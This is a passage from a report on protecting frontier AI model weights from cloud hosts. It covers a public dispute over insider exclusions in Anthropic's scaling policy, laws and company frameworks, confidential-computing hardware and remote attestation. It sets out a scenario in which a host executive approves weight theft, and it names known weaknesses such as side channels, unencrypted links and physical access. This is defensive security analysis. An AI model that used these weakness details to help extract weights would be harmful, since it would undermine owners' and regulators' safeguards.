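1. The policy put corporate espionage teams in scope and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
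2. Those companies ran Claude in many ordinary data centres, so the weights were there.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the records of its visits.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

For the last step, Habryka relied partly on the design guide Anthropic had published with Pattern Labs. The guide describes protections that would let a model owner avoid trusting its host, and he inferred that ordinary data centres did not yet have most of them.

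He did not expect such a theft soon. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He also did not call Anthropic's choice of hosts reckless. He objected because he thought a published promise should be literally true, and he would have accepted a policy that openly excluded large American competitors from the attackers it covered.

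Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton then pointed to the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

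Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made that argument more fully. He said the scenario was out of scope and separate from the security at cloud partners that Clinton had described. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, which he thought was close to the US cybersecurity agency's definition. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft while AI had roughly its current abilities. For models at that level, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

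The two also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka had understood it to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the figure to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky said he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the systems that process weights, which a host's staff have even if they are not authorised to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky agreed that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and said he did not know why the policy was worded differently.

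That concession weakened the case for the exclusion. If only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, an executive without that access is still in scope as part of a corporate espionage team. Karnofsky still did not accept that Anthropic was in breach. He added that excluding an attacker from the standard does not permit the theft, which Anthropic would still treat as a security incident.

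Other participants challenged the fourth step. One cited Amazon's claim that its system gives its own operators no access to customers' data. Another argued that data centres have many controls against dishonest staff, and that Habryka had not shown why these would fail.

Habryka's argument about the wording was stronger. The footnote on insiders was attached to the words "internal employees", Anthropic's explanation of the May change also referred to employees, and a separate clause dealt with partners. Neither side settled whether a host could have extracted the weights. That depended on how each host had set up its machines, which Anthropic would not discuss.

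### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

The next major version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole approach instead of clarifying the definition of an insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no list of attackers in and out of scope, no definition of a sophisticated insider, and no clause requiring the company to document security in partners' environments. Version 3.4 dates from July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

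The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, which it now says include "a number of noteworthy security controls", but it does not commit to any RAND level. Only in its recommendations for the industry does it call for security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, for models that could replace rare experts in weapons development or automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone, because if careful companies paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

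Under the policy's recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could matter for hosts, since Anthropic, for example, might not have to defend against Google. No such regime exists yet. For models that can automate AI research, the policy also recommends controls on the developer's own insiders, up to and including its chief executive.

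Hosts can still come under the policy indirectly, because the officer responsible for it reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its current security measures. Outsiders can compare successive reports, but they can no longer check a host against a published list of attackers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects more broadly that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

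Anthropic keeps its security targets in a separate roadmap, as public goals rather than firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of a model. It instead chose a prototype of its main work under extreme security, including isolated networks, and a method for checking which weights produced a given answer. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed its work, and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the matching physical controls, which matter most against a host's staff.

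### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires security controls for models with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology or hacking. These controls include threat modelling, layered defences, strict access management, checks on suppliers and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet defined a sufficient standard for "Critical" capability, and it promised to halt further development until it had. Unlike Anthropic's version 2.2, the framework does not sort attackers into those in scope and those excluded. Its supplier requirements would cover a host, but OpenAI does not say whether the host must withstand a theft ordered by its own management.

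Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says their value depends on other developers adopting them. RAND's SL3 covers industrial spies and insiders, so the levels show roughly which attackers Google DeepMind has in mind. The same uncertainty over a host's employees applies here, but it matters less to Google than to its rivals because Google owns many of the data centres that run its models.

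### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies regardless of who owns the building, so a provider that rents its machines has to secure them through its choice of host, its contract and its technical defences.

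The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must write a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. The code's security measures follow the weights wherever they go:

- a secure register of every device and place that stores them
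- encryption in storage and in transit
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
- confidential computing where appropriate
- physical access to data centres only for people who need it, with regular inspections
- background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain access

A provider needs a host's cooperation to meet several of these, since only the host can admit inspectors to its building. But the code binds the model's provider, while cloud companies fall under general cybersecurity rules in a separate EU directive, NIS2.

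California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers a host's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the law sets no minimum level of security and imposes no duties on companies merely for hosting a model. Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy does not contain all its security commitments.

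The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a silent theft by a host's employee might never have to be reported as a critical incident. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that future legislation count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Both laws place these duties on the developer, but an auditor who wants to inspect a rented data centre will probably need the host's permission. A developer that expects to be audited should therefore write auditors' right of access into its hosting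 contracts now.

### Writing down whom to trust

A model owner has to decide how far to trust each group of people at a particular host, since neither a security level nor the law determines this. The owner also has to record what it trusts each group to do, because trusting a company to keep machines running is different from trusting it not to read their memory. The table gives an invented example for one host.

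| Group at the host | Trusted to | Not trusted to | What the owner then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | Replace parts while a colleague watches | Work alone on a machine that holds decrypted weights | Escorts, cameras, removal of the weights before repairs |
| Administrators | Run the network and start machines | Read memory or change the model owner's software | Isolation that the host's software cannot override |
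| Executives | Honour the contract and report break-ins | Nothing further assumed | Defences that work even if staff cooperate in a theft |
| The host country's government | Use public legal procedures | Nothing further assumed | A choice of countries, and a plan for secret orders |

The rows depend on one another. Escorts work against a single dishonest technician because the escort would have to join the theft. They don't work if an executive gives orders to the technician, the escort and the staff who keep the camera recordings. An owner that distrusts the host's executives therefore can't rely on controls that only the host operates, and needs hardware protections or its own guards.

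Trusting a cloud company's executives not to steal a customer's model is defensible. A large company caught stealing one would face criminal charges and could lose many of its other customers, so Karnofsky's doubts about this scenario were reasonable. This reasoning is weaker for a new company with few customers, and for any host whose own models would improve a lot from the theft.

Governments are harder to assess. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret, but warned that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. Such a service might not need to break in, because it could order the host to give it access and keep quiet about it. An owner that uses hosts in several countries has to assess this risk for each country, and may decide that some models should not run in some of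 them.

An owner may decide not to defend against a group of attackers, as Anthropic did with sophisticated insiders. It should then explain why and describe the group clearly enough that its hosts' employees would recognise themselves in the description. It should also say what would make it reconsider, such as a host starting to train a rival model or a new model being capable enough to interest a state.

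## Isolating the weights while the model runs

A model owner that does not trust its host's administrators needs hardware that prevents them from reading the machine's memory, even though they control the software that the owner's software runs on. Confidential computing can provide this on the main processor and, since 2023, on some accelerators. How much it covers depends on the chip, so an owner that serves a model from several clouds gets different protection on each.

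### How TDX and SEV-SNP shut out the hypervisor

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main designs for server processors, each turn a whole virtual machine into a trusted execution environment. The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine and allocates its processor time and memory, but the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's contents.

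The processor creates a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine and keeps it where no software can reach it. A circuit in the processor encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The weights are therefore readable inside the processor, where the inference software uses them, but encrypted in the memory chips. If the hypervisor tries to read the virtual machine's memory, the processor does not apply the virtual machine's key, so the hypervisor gets only encrypted or blank data.

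Memory encryption does not always protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. AWS always encrypts memory on its recent processors, but a virtual machine gets its own key only when SEV-SNP is switched on. A key shared by the whole machine protects against someone who removes the memory chips, but not against the hypervisor, because the processor decrypts data for the hypervisor too.

Even with separate keys, a malicious hypervisor could make the software inside a virtual machine misbehave without learning the key. The hypervisor decides which physical memory lies behind each address the virtual machine uses, so it could swap two encrypted blocks or put back an old one. Both designs therefore track the owner of each page of memory (usually four kilobytes). SEV-SNP keeps a table that lists every page's owner and the address that owner uses for it. The processor checks the table and blocks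 writes to a page by anything other than its owner. The virtual machine also has to accept each page before using it, so if the hypervisor later swaps the page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of wrong data.

In TDX, a small program signed by Intel, called the TDX module, does this bookkeeping. The hypervisor must go through the module to add or remove a protected page and can't edit the records itself. In both designs, the processor also hides the virtual machine's register values whenever it pauses the machine and returns control to the hypervisor.

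"SEV" can mean either AMD's whole family of products or the original version, which encrypts memory but has no ownership checks. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google Cloud's announcement of confidential machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, mentions only "AMD SEV", so a model owner would have to ask Google which version these machines use.

### Amazon's Nitro System

TDX and SEV-SNP use the processor to protect customers' data from a hypervisor that may be hostile. Amazon's cloud instead relies on the Nitro System, a hypervisor and surrounding hardware that Amazon designed itself. Amazon says the system gives its staff no way to reach customers' data through it.

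In AWS's Nitro System, networking, storage and the commands that manage a server run on circuit boards called Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these are self-contained computers, physically separate from the main board that runs customers' work. The hypervisor on the main board is small and has no command line or remote login. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), a presentation by Wilson, an Amazon engineer.

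AWS says there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to these servers or to read the memory of the virtual machines on them. Even its most privileged administrators can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS also includes the restriction in its service terms, so violating it would be a breach of contract.

Under TDX, a host that wants the weights must find a flaw in Intel's product or get Intel's help. Under Nitro, Amazon is both the designer and the host. Nitro can stop a dishonest technician or a hacker with a stolen administrator password, but not Amazon as a whole, which could build and install a version that allows access. The no-access claim therefore does not rule out Habryka's scenario, in which an executive approves the theft.

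The claim also covers only the layers beneath a virtual machine. On Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon team runs the virtual machines that hold Claude, so Anthropic needs separate assurances about that team.

Unlike the Confidential Computing Consortium, AWS leaves attestation out of its definition of confidential computing. Amazon added attestation for ordinary virtual machines in 2025, which lets customers check their own software, but the evidence still comes from hardware that Amazon designed.

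### What NCC Group's review of Nitro could establish

In the last quarter of 2022, Amazon hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design, according to Redford's *Public Report* (2023). AWS quotes NCC Group's conclusion that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims, including that employees cannot log in to the underlying server and that no administrative command can reach customers' content on it.

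NCC Group relied mostly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on Amazon's internal design documents. It did not examine the implementation of particular components in detail and did no hands-on testing. The review is good evidence that the design would work as Amazon says, but it can't show that Amazon built the system to that design or has kept it the same since the report came out in May 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstated the review when they wrote that a third party had verified Amazon's implementation of these restrictions.

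Amazon has since produced stronger evidence for one component. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart. According to Wilson, 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof establish, among other things, that no unauthorised information flows between virtual machines. The proof applies to the code itself, whereas NCC Group had to rely on the engineers' description of the system. However, it covers only the isolation of virtual machines, not the Nitro Cards or people with physical access. Ali Saidi, another Amazon engineer, wrote that the company planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

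### Native accelerator support and bridging

A large model's weights are in the accelerators' own memory most of the time, so protection has to cover the accelerators as well as the main processor. The 2025 design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to do this.

With native support, the accelerator has a TEE of its own. It decrypts the weights internally, keeps outsiders away from its memory, switches off its debugging and measuring functions during the computation, and can produce its own attestation report. The guide gives two ways to deliver the weights to such a chip:

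- Only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor passes on encrypted data that it can't read, so it needs no TEE.
- The main processor decrypts the weights inside its own TEE, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across. This requires a TEE on both chips.

Bridging is for accelerators that lack these features. It extends the processor's TEE to the accelerator, and the hardware blocks access to the accelerator from anywhere else. The guide describes this approach as "not airtight" because the weights cross from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. It mentions the risk of side channels, and an attacker could also physically tap the connection. A bridged accelerator still needs isolated, encrypted memory and disabled debugging, so a TEE on the processor can't protect the weights on a chip with none of these.

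The guide leaves out the connections between accelerators. This is a large omission for frontier models, because each copy of the weights is spread over several chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Software can also send the weights themselves over these connections.

### NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's GPUs have native support but have so far mostly depended on the processor's TEE as well. For one release of its software, NVIDIA required processors with SEV-SNP or TDX. In that arrangement, the weights reach the GPU as follows:

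1. The owner's virtual machine starts inside the processor's TEE and receives the key to the weights once it has passed its checks.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key, which the host does not know.
3. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them with the session key and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can see.
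4. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory, which it closes to outside requests.

Bounce buffers add delay because the processor has to encrypt and copy everything once more. IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* presents Intel's TDX Connect as the next step. TDX Connect lets an approved device exchange data directly with the virtual machine's protected memory over an encrypted link.

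The Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU with this kind of protection, which shipped in July 2023. According to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the H100 protects its memory with access control rather than encryption. Some control messages between the processor and GPU also remain readable, and the timing of transfers could leak information. The H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it harder to tap than separate memory modules.

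The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the encryption works across up to eight GPUs in its B200 and B300 servers. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3. Larger installations join 72 GPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA extended support to Blackwell racks of that size only in October 2026. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI already use Blackwell to protect the weights of models that run on customers' premises.

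NVIDIA describes a single protected area in Rubin, its newest generation, that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported that a Rubin rack encrypts every connection. NVIDIA says Rubin protects the GPUs' memory, but its overview doesn't specify whether it uses encryption or access control to do so.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, criticizes Blackwell because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's TEE, when the accelerator itself should control them. Someone who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP, as researchers have done, may therefore also get past the GPU's protection. The draft also notes that chip companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their products should withstand. This exclusion matters more to a model owner that rents machines than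 to one that keeps them in its own guarded building, because a host's staff can open the rented machines.

NVIDIA's newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, suits labs that rent whole machines without a host's hypervisor. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched it on 21 October for frontier model developers who use other companies' clouds. The developer manages all the software on a dedicated machine. Google Cloud is adding support on its Blackwell racks, while CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius and Nscale already support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form.

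The main processors in those Blackwell racks are NVIDIA's Grace chips, which have neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. Something else must protect the weights while they pass through the processor's memory, and Sina's report of the launch does not explain what.

### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs

Less is public about the accelerators that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Google's fullest description is *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which covers a service that processes private data from people's phones. The service's main processors use AMD's TEE. Its TPUs have no such TEE, but run on what Google calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform accepts only approved, attested software and gives nobody command-line access. Servers prove their identity to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Google built the platform on TPUs from the sixth generation,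 Trillium, onwards.

A month before Google published that description, a Google representative told elsiejang1 at a workshop that TPUs did not support confidential computing on the chip. The two statements are compatible because Google's measures lock down the server around the TPU rather than put a TEE inside it. This resembles Amazon's argument more than NVIDIA's.

NCC Group also reviewed Google's system over 100 person-days, including source code for some components. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewers Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system protects users' data well against a malicious insider, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data. They thought no practical design could avoid this, because whoever designs and builds the chip can always add a hidden way to extract data.

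Google wrote about users' data, and it has not said whether Anthropic or other outside model owners get the same hardened platform. Google also counts the guards and locks at its own data centres among the protections, but a TPU that another company leases for its own site would have to rely on that company's instead.

According to AWSInsider (2024), Amazon set three goals for AI hardware in 2024: prevent the host from reaching the weights, let customers keep the weights from their own staff, and encrypt every externally accessible link between devices. Amazon also said that Trainium2 would support an end-to-end encrypted path. Wilson's 2026 presentation also applies the no-access claim to AI accelerators "by design" but gives no detail about the chips.

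AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* confirms that traffic on the network between Trainium2 servers is encrypted. Up to 64 Trainium2 chips work together over a separate connection called NeuronLink. Amazon does not appear to have said whether NeuronLink is encrypted, and elsiejang1 found no public sign of memory encryption on the chip.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a protected virtual machine through AMD's SEV-TIO extension. elsiejang1 treats this as a case of bridging, since the GPU has no TEE of its own. But SEV-TIO encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, so it avoids the weakness that Pattern Labs and Anthropic conceded.

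| Chip family | Protected | Unprotected or weaker | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Chip memory, by access control; data on the processor link, by encryption | No encryption of chip memory or GPU links; some readable control messages | How much timing patterns reveal |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | As Hopper, plus encrypted links among up to eight GPUs; support for 72-GPU racks since October 2026 | Isolation depends on the processor's TEE; physical attacks out of scope | Whether chip memory is encrypted; protection on Grace processors |
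| NVIDIA Rubin | Chip memory, processor links and GPU links across a 72-GPU rack | Physical attacks, unless NVIDIA has widened its scope | How the chip protects its memory |
| Google TPU | Approved software only, no administrator login, encrypted traffic between servers (all in Private AI Compute) | No TEE on the chip as of October 2025 | Whether outside model owners get this platform; encryption of chip memory and chip-to-chip links |
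| Amazon Trainium | Nitro's limits on staff; encrypted network between servers | Amazon is both host and designer | Encryption of chip memory and NeuronLink |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to the processor's TEE, if the host uses SEV-TIO | No TEE on the chip | Encryption of links between GPUs |

TPUs and Trainium may have security features that haven't been publicly disclosed. Anthropic may well have seen confidential documents about both chips, since it is among the largest customers for each. But outsiders can't compare the security of Claude on those chips with its security on NVIDIA's.

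### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model so little that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid it, at least by NVIDIA's own measurements. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters stored at one byte each, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, running the same virtual machine with and without confidential computing. Each request was for 1,024 tokens of output. The table shows how much throughput, in tokens per second, fell with confidential computing on.

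| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% for the shorter prompts and 2.8% for the longer ones. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which only two of the 14 results reach. A service that needs 1,000 servers without protection would need about 52 more at a loss of 4.9%, or 81 more at the worst result of 7.5%. The extra servers are a real expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but they would cost a tiny fraction of what homomorphic encryption would.

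NVIDIA says the loss occurs because encryption delays each piece of work sent to the GPU and because data moves more slowly between the processor and the GPU. It says that giving the GPU more work at a time reduces the first delay. That does not obviously fit the results for shorter prompts, where the loss grew as the number of requests rose from four to 128.

The figures cover steady running, not the time it takes to load a model. Slower transfers should lengthen loading, which matters to a service that adds servers when demand rises. The baseline is also a virtual machine, so the figures omit any speed a lab would lose by moving from bare machines to virtual ones. NVIDIA promises near-normal speed for Rubin as well, but these tests do not cover it. Amazon says that encrypting the network between servers does not reduce Trainium2's performance.

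### The trusted computing base

Confidential computing reduces the number of components that an owner has to trust, but never to zero. The trusted computing base is everything that could expose the weights if it were faulty or malicious. For a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU, it includes:

- the processor and its firmware, from Intel or AMD
- the GPU and its firmware, from NVIDIA
- the guest operating system and drivers
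- the inference software, its libraries and the tools that built them
- the services that check the machine and release the key

The hypervisor and the host's operating system are not trusted. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a setup that also keeps out administrators with full control of the host. It runs each container in a small protected virtual machine, which fetches and unpacks the model inside the encrypted area. NVIDIA publishes this setup as a reference design for other companies.

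A lot of software remains on the list. A TEE protects whatever runs inside it, including code with bugs. If a flaw in the inference software lets an attacker run commands through a specially written prompt, those commands run inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this kind of flaw and about malicious code in third-party libraries. They advise starting from an empty software image and adding only what the model needs. NVIDIA, by contrast, advertises that companies can move existing models into a TEE without changing their code, which makes adoption easier but also brings the code's existing flaws inside.

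The choice of TEE affects how much software an attacker can target. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a complete virtual machine, including an operating system and its background services, each of which may have flaws. A smaller TEE that holds only the program that loads and runs the model would give an attacker less code to attack. This program does not need to be secret, because the owner can keep the weights and architecture in separate encrypted files. Other parties can then audit the code, and the owner can use it for several models.

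Checking each piece of software separately may also be insufficient. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually permitted operations to leak data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and verifies both individual tasks and their order. It also removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. Alternatively, an owner could restrict the accelerator to a few large, combined operations that the owner has checked for leaks. That would not require help from chip companies, but it would make the inference software harder to write.

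The vendors' firmware is the hardest part for an owner to replace or inspect. New hardware security features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to press for them while the vendors are still designing the chips.

### Cohere's published list of risks

*Security Model*, published by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, gives an unusually clear account of what the company trusts in Model Vault Encrypted. This service runs Cohere's models inside TDX or SEV-SNP with a protected NVIDIA GPU to keep customers' prompts and answers from both the cloud provider and Cohere. The same isolation could protect the weights from the cloud provider, though Cohere does not promise this.

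Cohere says customers must trust the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the software, and the process that builds it. Most of Cohere's own software is open to inspection, but Cohere acknowledges that some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform are not. Attestation can show that these parts are genuine and which version is running, but not that they are free of flaws or backdoors.

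Cohere also lists four risks that its design does not eliminate: side channels in the TEE hardware, attacks that need deep physical access, what an observer can learn from the timing and size of traffic, and the host's power to stop the service. The last is the least serious for a model owner worried about theft, because the host learns nothing by switching a machine off.

Physical access is the most serious risk to weights on rented machines. A model owner that copies Cohere's list should describe this risk more broadly. Cohere's examples are measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals and probing the chip directly, which all seem to require a specialist laboratory. Researchers have since extracted secrets from TEEs with much cheaper equipment.

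## Checking a machine before trusting it with the weights

A trusted execution environment protects the weights only if the machine has one and the model owner's software is running inside it. A dishonest host could run that software on an ordinary server without telling the owner. Remote attestation lets the owner check both conditions before a key management system releases the key to the weights.

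### The procedure

With Intel's TDX, a check has six steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it, from the virtual firmware to the operating system's kernel. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition combines the old value with the new hash, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. This is called measured boot.
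2. The verifier, which is the program that does the checking, sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine puts the nonce into a 64-byte field of its report. The processor adds the register values, and a small Intel program on the host, running in a TEE of its own, signs the result. The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the machine's signing key to Intel's root certificate. It also checks that Intel has not revoked any of them.
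5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list that the owner has approved, and confirms settings such as whether debugging is off.
6. The verifier gives its verdict, often as a signed token that other services can check.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how CENSUS, a Greek security company, tried this on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The basic checks worked. The testers calculated the expected value of the kernel's register from a standard Ubuntu image, and the live machine's value matched. They did not do the same for the register that covers the virtual firmware's settings, which is harder to predict because its contents vary. An owner would have to record that value from a machine it already trusts, or leave it out of the policy.

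### Evidence from the accelerator

The GPU needs its own check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this check works on the H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a malicious driver could supply a false one. The verifier then compares up to 64 measurements with reference values that NVIDIA signs for each version of its driver and firmware.

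The verifier needs composite attestation, which ties the processor's report to the GPU's report to show that both come from the same machine. Otherwise, a host could pair a genuine processor report with one from a protected GPU in another building, then send the weights to an unprotected GPU.

Intel offered a service for this, but it did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so the testers built the link themselves. Their virtual machine created a certificate and put the certificate's hash in the report that the processor signed. The verifier then accepted the GPU's result only over a connection that used the same certificate. This showed that the result came from the virtual machine the verifier had just checked.

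*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPU's evidence inside the data that the processor signs. It also relies on the encrypted session between the two chips to ensure that the data goes to the GPU that passed the check. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected containers on many servers, likewise combines everything into one report per server. *PRA-TLS* (2026) tests for the same machine more directly. One protected program encrypts the nonce with a key that only programs on that machine can derive, so decryption fails if an attacker passes the request to another machine.

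All of these methods depend on the software inside the virtual machine. CENSUS pointed out that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, and a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session. The processor-side measurements must therefore include the driver. Every GPU that holds part of a frontier model must also produce a passing report.

### Who should run the verifier

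| Verifier | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Comes with the cloud service; can confirm that the machine is in the host's own data centre | The owner has to accept the host's word |
| Chip maker | Knows its own chips and firmware; works on many clouds | One more online service that can make mistakes; a separate one for each chip maker |
| Third party | Independent of the host; can apply one policy everywhere | One more company to trust and audit |
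| Model owner | Adds nobody to the list of trusted parties | Needs specialists and constant updates |

Whether the owner should check the hardware's evidence itself or rely on the host's verifier depends mainly on whether it is defending against the host. *TEE engineering Part 1* explains that customers of Microsoft's attestation service check a signature from Microsoft instead of the hardware's evidence. This is convenient for an owner worried about outside hackers, but it does not protect against the host's executives, who could order their own verifier to approve a machine.

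A chip maker's service is a better choice for that purpose, because the owner has to trust the chip maker anyway. CENSUS wrote that Intel could sign a falsified report that would pass any verifier, but thought this unlikely. The service can still introduce errors. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service and advises customers to compare the token it returns with the original report.

Owners can check reports themselves instead of using the service, since Intel publishes the certificates, revocation lists and firmware data that a verifier needs. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a compromise in which a separate verifier applies the policy but sends specialised evidence to NVIDIA's or Intel's service. Third-party verification is less developed. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara (2025), of Intel Labs, proposed a hierarchy of services that would check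 a workload once and store their endorsement for others to look up.

For frontier weights, running a verifier is worth the extra work. The owner can still use the host's verifier as a second check on where the machine is.

### Firmware rules and repeated checks

A strict policy accepts only the newest firmware, so a machine with a publicly known flaw fails the check. A loose policy allows older versions for a grace period, which helps because updates can break things. When CENSUS installed version 565 of an NVIDIA driver instead of the version 550 that Google's setup called for, the virtual machine crashed. A company that applied every update on the day it came out could take its own service offline.

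The same choice arises with the owner's own software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start a retired version that has a known flaw, and that this version will pass the check if its measurement is still on the approved list. Here the owner has little reason to be lenient, because it controls the update schedule and can remove the old measurement as soon as the replacement is running.

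Checking the machine again while it runs takes little time. In most of the dataset tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, producing the Intel and NVIDIA evidence took about a second. Repeated checks can reveal that a chip maker has revoked a certificate, or that firmware that passed last week now has a known flaw. They will probably miss an attacker who takes over the inference software while it is running, because the registers still hold the values from start-up. A failed check also comes after the machine has decrypted the weights, so the owner can stop sending it work and refuse it further keys but cannot undo a theft.

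### Several clouds, several kinds of evidence

Attestation evidence differs even within one cloud. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists three signers: a software security module that Google manages, AMD's security processor and Intel's TDX module. Google's module covers the boot loader and kernel, and the other two cover hardware and firmware. TDX has four registers that software can extend after launch, whereas SEV-SNP records only a launch measurement, so the owner must find another way to cover whatever loads later.

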